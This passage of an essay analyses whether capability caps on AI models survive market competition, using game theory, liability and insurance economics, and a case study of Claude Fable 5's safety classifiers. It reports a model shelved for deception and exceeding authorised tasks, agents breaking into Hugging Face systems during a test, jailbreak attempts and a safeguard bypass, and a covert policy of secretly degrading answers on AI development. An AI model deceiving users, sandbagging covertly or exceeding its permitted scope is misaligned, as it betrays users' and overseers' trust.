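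A large enough penalty makes both sellers better off, since each earns 100 instead of 90. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts it while refusing to adopt the same restriction alone. Askell and colleagues describe Microsoft calling for regulation of facial recognition. A company that isn't liable for misuse might not recover the cost of safeguards against it.

A seller who is certain that the rival will keep its cap still earns 30 more by dropping its own, so trust alone doesn't solve the problem. Trust helps when the same sellers compete year after year, because each can keep its cap as long as the other does and drop it for good if the other cheats. Cheating then brings 30 extra in the first year but costs 10 in every later year, so it doesn't pay for a seller who values each year's profit at more than 75% of the previous year's.

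An informal agreement to cap a product, such as the one German carmakers reached on top speeds, works best when there are few sellers and each can see what the others are doing. AI companies would have trouble copying it because parts of a cap are invisible from outside, and newcomers can enter with models that anyone may download. A seller may also expect a year's lead to settle the contest, in which case the threat of later punishment wouldn't deter it. Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

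This result depends entirely on the payoffs, which are invented. If a cap blocks only a small part of what customers do, a lone uncapped seller might earn 101 instead of 130, and a little pride or fear of bad publicity would be enough to make sellers keep the cap. The payoffs can also change if restraint brings in money or talent.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care.

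Suppose that this reputation is worth 35 to a seller who is the only one with a cap. Next to an uncapped rival, that seller earns 95 with the cap and would earn 90 without it, so it keeps the cap. The rival earns 130 without a cap and would earn 100 with one, so it stays uncapped. The market ends up with one capped seller and one uncapped seller. That suits customers who want a cap for their own protection, but it does little for outsiders, since a criminal can use the uncapped product. Both sellers would adopt the cap only if it were worth more than 30 to each of them even when both had it.

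### A race that could end in disaster

The two sellers above lose nothing if someone uses their products to cause a catastrophe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add that possibility. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where

- *p* is the performance of the developer's AI and *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster;
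- *X_p* and *X_s* are the computing power spent on performance and on safety;
- *A* and *B* are constants, and α and β are how quickly the spending pays off;
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless somebody causes a disaster, in which case there is no prize and every developer loses *d*.

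Take two equal developers whose AIs each have odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, of avoiding disaster, and let θ be 1. One of them doubles its performance by lifting restrictions and spends nothing more on safety. Its odds halve to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. Leaving aside *d* and the price of computing power, the results are:

| | Chance of a disaster | First developer's expected prize | Second developer's expected prize |
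| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrained | 9.8% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| First lifts restrictions | 14.0% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Both lift restrictions | 18.1% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though a disaster now wipes out the prize for everyone. With these figures, a developer prefers restraint whatever the other does only if *d* is more than three times the prize. Like L in the buyer's calculation, *d* covers only the developer's own losses.

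Jensen and colleagues expect this conflict between safety and performance to arise when a maker chooses where its product may operate. Their example is a self-driving mode that works on highways but could also be switched on in city streets. The highway-only version effectively has a domain cap. In other cases θ may be low or even negative because customers want both safety and performance. The conflict then weakens or disappears.

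They also find that when safety and performance conflict strongly, narrowing the gap between two developers makes disaster more likely, because each cuts corners to get ahead. Giving one developer a small advantage can make things worse, but a big enough advantage can make the outcome almost perfectly safe, because that developer can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety.

A cap should last longest at a company with a large lead. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also admits that leading helps Anthropic pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

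### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies now allow for competitive pressure. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop the required safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with version 3.0, which separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The new version still allows for a delay, but mainly when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

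Anthropic gave several reasons. It said the strictest safeguards had proved very hard for one company to achieve, the political climate had turned against regulation, and tests of dangerous abilities were often too ambiguous to persuade others to act. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

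That argument is about safety, whereas the two sellers in the game cared only about profit. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave illustrative numbers for it. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome when it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Competition can therefore weaken the restraint of even a company that would gladly give up the money. But the reasoning depends on the company's belief that its rivals are more dangerous, and several companies can believe that about one another at once.

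OpenAI made its own policy conditional earlier, in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

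A clause like this could discourage a rival from cutting safeguards, because any advantage would be brief. It also means one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. Neither written policy, though, shows that a company has removed a cap from a product already on sale.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to make it possible for companies to slow down together.

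### Two companies that held back

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 ran counter to this argument. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

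OpenAI gave up some sales to a company competing hard for the same customers, so the competitive argument can't be true of every safety decision. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and another such episode could have hurt the company far more than a late release. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. The decision is good evidence that a seller will hold back a model that might harm its own customers or reputation, but little evidence about whether it would withhold a reliable model because a stranger might misuse it.

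Anthropic's decision fits that description better. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

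He also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. That pause is a blunt cap, like the earlier restriction of Mythos Preview. The training delay doesn't weaken any product on sale, but it exposes Anthropic to the same risk of losing customers to a faster rival.

How much Anthropic gave up is in dispute. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered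 whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

Both descriptions could be right, since a delay that hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives can still make a product six weeks late. If the delay hardly affected the product's release either, Anthropic gave up little by holding back, and its restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave when it had more to lose.

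As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build better ones. The AI Futures Project considers this more significant. It predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

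Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. Anthropic has adopted roughly a fifth of that wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer badly inadequate and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 km/h to 85. But it is what we would expect, given the two-seller game, from a company that wants to slow the race without losing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leader has more room to hold back and more to gain from a rule that slows everyone.

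### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not think restraint would lose the company its position. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier at $83 a share, and the shares had dropped below that price the week before. They were up about 7% at the opening that day, according to Nolan. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), published by the South Korean news site inews24, reported that they closed at $106.45, a gain of 15.86% that added about $190 billion to the company's value.

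정 gives analysts' view that the safety measures had raised confidence in the company, but also mentions investors looking for a bargain after the previous week's fall. Several other things were happening at once:

- The shares had already risen about 11% on the Friday before the essay appeared, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).
- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treats this as the main cause.
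- Traders were also passing on rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026).
- The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, and Alphabet, a competitor that had announced no such delay, gained 7.4%.

Cybersecurity companies did unusually well that day, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. A postponed training run at Anthropic wouldn't obviously help them, but news about encryption might, so the encryption story probably moved prices. More than half of Anthropic's gain also came after the market opened, when investors had already had a chance to react to the delay.

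The delay didn't cause a collapse, but nobody can tell from one day's trading whether it raised the price or prevented a bigger rise. Investors might have approved for reasons unrelated to demand for weaker AI, such as a lower risk of lawsuits or a better chance of a law that slowed Anthropic's rivals. Customers had nothing to react to yet, because the models they were paying for hadn't changed.

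## The case that insurers, institutions or law must create the demand

Supporters of a third view accept that customers won't pay much to protect strangers, and that a seller who caps its model when competitors don't will lose business. They think capped models can still sell if someone makes it expensive to sell uncapped ones. For example, a court could make the seller of an uncapped model pay damages, or an insurer could charge that seller more.

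### How liability encourages care

The economist Steven Shavell sets out the basic theory in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Someone who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. Society does best when this total is as low as possible:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Because they bear the cost of both the precautions and the harm, the cheapest level of care for them is also the best for society. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the court requires. If the court sets its standard at the level that is best for society, meeting it is cheaper than risking damages.

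Suppose an AI model could help someone cause a $1 billion disaster, and its maker can sell one of three versions. The figures are invented. The cost of each cap on the model's abilities is the profit the maker loses when customers want the missing ability.

| Version | Lost profit per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
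| Narrow cap | $4 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $9 million |
| Broad cap | $12 million | 0.2% | $2 million | $14 million |

A company sells the uncapped version if it doesn't have to pay for harm to strangers, and switches to the narrow cap if it must pay for all the harm. Even then it rejects the broad cap, which would cost another $8 million to prevent $3 million of expected harm.

Shavell finds that liability matters less when the victims are the company's own customers, because customers who know a product is dangerous already pay less for it. Strangers harmed by the product can't put the same pressure on the company, since they weren't buying from it.

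### When the company cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have.

A company worth $150 million would behave the same way in the example above. Without a cap, it faces a 2% chance of losing $150 million, an expected loss of $3 million a year. The narrow cap costs $4 million, so the company drops it, even though a disaster would do $1 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the company would keep the cap only if it had more than about $267 million to lose. Under the negligence rule, $200 million would be enough, because a company with the required cap would owe nothing.

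The largest AI companies could pay $1 billion in damages, but some disasters would bankrupt any of them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed everything a company owns, it has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. The article recommends punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victims' losses. Courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents, because increasing damages that a company already can't pay has no effect.

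The law could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they sell a dangerous product. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that this requirement keeps out the firms with the least reason to be careful. It also keeps out some firms that would do more good than harm, which in AI could mean promising start-ups.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy. The $150 million company wouldn't choose to buy $1 billion of cover, because 85% of the premium would go towards damages it could never have paid. If the law required it to buy the cover, it would pay a fair premium of $20 million a year without the cap or $5 million with it. Accepting the cap would cost it $4 million but save it $15 million in premiums.

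This works only if the insurer can tell whether the cap is effective. An insurer that can't will charge the same premium either way, so the company will drop the cap. The company then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer pays for the disaster. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can be worse than a minimum asset requirement when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are.

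### When nobody can trace the harm

Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. Suppose an attacker wrote a computer virus with one of four equally popular AI models, and nobody knows which. Each seller is 25% likely to be responsible, so none of them pays.

Courts have sometimes divided the damages by market share instead. Here each seller would pay a quarter. But as Shavell notes, market share is a poor guide when some products are safer than others. A seller with an effective cap would pay as much as an uncapped rival of the same size.

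*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that when attackers use AI to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it, the victims may not know that an AI was involved.

Shavell proposes raising damages when injurers often escape liability. If courts trace one case in ten, they should charge ten times the harm. That restores the incentive in theory, but the company in the example would then owe $10 billion, which brings back the problem of companies that can't pay.

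An uncapped substitute could also weaken liability. Shavell gives the example of a negligent surgeon who isn't liable for a death that would have happened even if the surgeon had operated properly. An AI company might similarly argue that an attacker who used its model would have succeeded with a rival's uncapped one.

Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring a cap before anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what the system costs to run. Those responsible for catastrophic misuse of AI may be unable to pay or may escape a lawsuit, which favours regulation. Knowledge of the risk may favour liability, because companies often know more about their own models than a regulator does. *A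 Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. For example, a regulator could require a basic cap, while liability gave companies a reason to improve on it.

### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that insurers can often regulate risk better than governments. Once a customer has paid the premium, every accident avoided saves the insurer money. The insurer can charge careful customers less, make precautions a condition of cover, and refuse claims from customers who lied about their precautions. Competition also helps, because an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can require it and attract customers with a lower premium.

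Insurers sometimes pay for precautions that protect other people. Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters car theft in general, so much of the benefit goes to other owners, and too few people would buy it for themselves. Insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who installed it, because they also insured many of those other cars. An insurer that covers thousands of hospitals against cyberattacks would likewise gain from a cap on AI's hacking ability. But if it doesn't insure the AI companies, it has no premium to cut and would have to lobby for a law.

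Refusing cover can be more powerful than raising its price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how, in 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most shipowners stopped carrying the oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The insurers were following government sanctions, but the case shows how much a business can depend on being insurable. Refusing cover creates demand for capped AI only if insurers still cover the capped version, though, and some now want to exclude all AI.

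Two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that insurers do much regulating. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises the critics' examples, which include insurers that charged too little to win customers and insurers that encouraged box-ticking or hiding information to avoid liability. Insurance also makes people less careful, so an insurer has to undo that effect before it can make anyone safer.

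Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* presents it as a success, in which questionnaires and lower premiums led companies to improve their security. But Schwarcz and Wolff report that the questionnaires miss important technical details and that insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies often don't save money by improving their security. Insurers that ask for closer inspections risk losing customers to less demanding rivals. Insurers were also unprepared for a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff's account is more convincing because it explains why the incentives failed, whereas the OECD article gives no figures for the improvement.

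Schwarcz and Wolff still expect insurers to do well with some AI risks, such as self-driving car crashes, which, unlike attacks with biological weapons, are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the law could fix much of this. Trout proposes requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. No rival insurer could then offer easier inspections. Each developer would also help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want their models capped. The danger is that the developers would own the insurer that sets their rules.

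Governments could also license private inspectors and pay them well for doing the job properly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies see how thorough their inspector is before deciding whether to be safe. In this model, paying inspectors only when they catch an unsafe company works badly, because inspectors whose thoroughness persuades companies to be safe catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in good inspections. It works better to pay inspectors unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught, which requires the government to be able to find those mistakes itself.

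Liability is still necessary. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

### When the purchaser is not the user

The buyer of an AI often isn't its user. A pupil may want a chatbot that writes the whole essay, while the school paying for it wants one that asks questions and points out mistakes. V, the value of the lost ability to the buyer, is then negative for the school, so it would choose the capped version even without a discount.

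Employers have a similar conflict with their staff. An employee may like an agent that can send payments without approval because it saves an hour a day. The employer gets some benefit from that hour, but loses the money if the agent pays the wrong person. If the law also makes the employer pay for harm its employees cause to others, the employer has a financial reason to limit the agent in ways that protect strangers. Shavell recommends this kind of liability when the employee couldn't afford the damages and the employer has some control over the risk.

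Business customers can insist on limits too. CSIS notes that they routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have insurance, and they could also refuse to work with suppliers who have uncapped agents.

Users can often get around a limit they dislike. A pupil can open a different chatbot at home, and an employee can paste company files into a personal account. A buyer can prevent this only if it controls the device or can punish people for breaking the rules, so an employer is usually better able to enforce a limit than a parent.

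Buyers may also choose too many limits. An IT manager who is blamed for every leak but gets no credit for the time colleagues save will buy a more restricted AI than the company needs. Competitors with more sensible restrictions may eventually force the company to reconsider. Until then, the seller has a customer for limits that do more harm than good.

### Four questions that divide the three views

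Four questions help predict whether a cap will last: whom it protects, how much wanted ability it removes, whether anyone can verify it, and whether an uncapped substitute is available. The answers differ across the three views.

| Question | Buyers will pay for restraint | Competition removes caps | Others must create the demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does the cap protect? | Caps that protect the buyer sell well. Those that protect strangers depend on the seller's reputation. | Caps that protect strangers disappear first. Buyers keep a few limits for themselves, mostly as settings they can turn off. | Caps that protect strangers last only where going without one brings a penalty, a higher premium or a lost contract. |
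| How much wanted ability does it cost? | Buyers accept the loss if the cap saves them more. | Caps last only if few customers notice them. | Buyers accept even a large loss if going without the cap costs them more. |
| Can anyone verify it? | Trustworthy ratings increase sales of capped products. | Ratings make little difference, because customers still prefer the more capable product. | Insurers and regulators reward caps they can test. Otherwise they reward paperwork. |
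| Is an uncapped substitute within reach? | Many buyers stay with the capped product anyway. | Customers leave once a rival is nearly as good. | The cap lasts if the same rules also apply to the substitute. |

The second and third views are hard to tell apart where no law or insurer is involved, since both predict that a costly cap protecting strangers will disappear. They differ when a penalty applies to one seller but customers can easily buy from another seller the penalty doesn't cover. The second view suggests that the penalty could then drive customers away from the capped product without protecting anyone. The third view holds only if enough buyers need insurance, permits or contracts that the uncapped seller can't offer.

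## How Claude Fable 5 fared as a restricted version of a stronger model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single AI model under two names. It sold the version with cybersecurity safeguards to anyone as Claude Fable 5, and let a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure use the version without them as Claude Mythos 5. The two versions differ only in their safeguards, so any gap in performance between them is due to those safeguards.

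The release is useful evidence of how customers react to a cap, but other factors could also have affected their reactions. Fable 5 was expensive, came with a new rule about keeping customers' data, and was off the market for most of its first three weeks.

### The classifiers and the safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal.

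The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive work in general, and in Anthropic's tests Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with the classifiers running. The biology and chemistry classifiers diverted most requests of any kind in those fields. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could do real scientific work.

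Blocking more requests that are probably harmless lets fewer dangerous ones through. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A lenient setting catches 8 of the dangerous ones and diverts 20 harmless ones. A strict setting catches all 10 but diverts 200 harmless ones. The strict setting catches two more dangerous requests but diverts 180 more harmless ones, so it is worth using if answering a dangerous request does more than 90 times as much harm as diverting a harmless one.

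A very wide margin can make sense when a missed dangerous request could lead to an epidemic and a false positive only gives the user a slightly worse answer. The fallback strengthens the case, because a refusal would be worse for the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

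There is some evidence that the cap protected outsiders. People Anthropic invited to attack the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Nobody can know how many attacks criminals would have carried out with an uncapped version.

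One drawback of the cap for Anthropic was the staff time it required. In the month before launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards. But the cap also let it start selling sooner. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. A seller that has already ruled out an uncapped release gains from a cap, even a crude one. The two-seller game above omitted this possibility because both sellers could drop their caps at any time.

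### Why the equal prices prove little

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, but double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic gave no discount for accepting the cap, so Fable 5 customers got less than Mythos 5 customers for the same money, and D in the buyer's calculation was zero.

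People bought Fable 5 anyway, but most of them couldn't have bought Mythos 5. Their alternatives were Opus 4.8, a rival's model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or nothing. The invented figures below show what each version would be worth to two customers over a year, after subtracting its price.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law firm | $50,000 | $49,000 | $40,000 |
| Biotechnology company | $200,000 | $60,000 | $55,000 |

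The cap costs the law firm $1,000 and the biotechnology company $140,000, but both buy Fable 5, so they look the same in Anthropic's sales figures.

A cleaner test would be to offer both versions to the same customers at the same price, then cut the price of the capped version until some switched. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for network defenders, had access to both. But Anthropic picked them because they need the ability that the cap removes, so their choices would be a poor guide to what other buyers want.

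### What the cap cost users

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Independent testers ran into the safeguards more often, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

| What people were doing | How often the safeguards intervened |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary use, by Anthropic's count | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
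| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company | Nearly 100% of questions |

Vals AI published two sets of scores. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. In the other, every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals as failures |
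| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index, a broad measure of useful work | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, while its overall score barely changed. Both results are possible because the size of the drop depends on how many questions the classifiers flag:

drop = share of questions refused × share of those that Opus 4.8 got right

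The GPQA Diamond score dropped by 37.6 percentage points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 got nine in ten of the refused questions right, Fable 5 refused about 42%. The Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points. If Opus 4.8 got three in four of the refused questions right there, they made up about 0.3% of the index. GPQA Diamond has many biology and chemistry questions, and the Vals Index evidently contains very little that the classifiers flag.

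Anthropic's 5% is an average of the same kind. Among 100 customers, for example, 96 might write software or contracts and never see a fallback, while four biologists see one every time. If they all use the model equally often, the classifiers intervene in 4% of sessions overall but in all of the biologists' sessions.

The score of 55.56% overstates what most users lost, because it applies only to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API without switching on the fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, a chemist whose question was flagged got an answer from Opus 4.8. That weaker model can often answer even hard exam questions, and a score that included its answers to flagged questions still ranked second on GPQA Diamond.

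Longer, more practical tasks give a better idea of the loss. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, so a user who fell back to Opus lost about 5 points. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, although those tasks may also have been harder. GPT-5.5 led by 1 point on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and by 2 points on the whole exam, so the safeguards explain at most part of OpenAI's lead.

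Some early interventions were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. According to the article, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, so annoyed customers could switch to a less restricted one.

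That quick correction also shows one reason a capped model is hard to certify. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score from June may not describe the product sold in July. Even professional testers had trouble telling which model they were measuring, because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer.

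### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a hidden limit, which Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. If a user asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as designing AI chips or building systems to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic planned to weaken these answers by methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and would not tell the user.

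Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The backlash started within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

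Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, was just as angry, but he accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called them frustrating but consistent. He objected to Anthropic making the model less intelligent without telling him, and suspected it did so to protect its lead.

The cap affected only 3 requests in 10,000, but keeping it secret made it much more harmful. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem is too hard for the model or the maker has weakened the answer. That doubt extends to every answer on the subject, including the good ones. It was also unclear whom the limit protected, since a cap on building rival AI helps the seller whether or not it makes anyone safer.

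Anthropic apologised and changed the policy by the following evening. It said it would send flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8 and notify users when it did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard, the company said, can be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

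Public anger led Anthropic to stop hiding the restriction within about a day, but the company kept it in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Stratechery, the order covered even the company's foreign employees. The government had learned of a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

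The company argued that the bypass exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. The order applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Fable 5's customers lost it completely despite its unusually strict safeguards, while people using GPT-5.5 were unaffected.

Because of the cap, Anthropic's customers had permission (A in the buyer's calculation) to use Fable 5 for three days. The government then withdrew that permission over a fault in the cap. The case may be unusual, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government, which had blacklisted it in March over national security concerns. Fortune (2026) described the shutdown as part of a continuing feud. If politics influenced the order, other sellers of capped models might fare better.

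The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This extended the restrictions where they would annoy the most people, since few customers do virology, whereas programming was the main use of Fable 5, according to Alberto in *Fable is Back*.

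Alberto also quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had capped Fable 5 voluntarily at launch. After 1 July, it could still adjust the classifiers, but it risked another shutdown if it loosened them too far, so the cap no longer depended on commercial pressure alone.

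### How the cap narrowed

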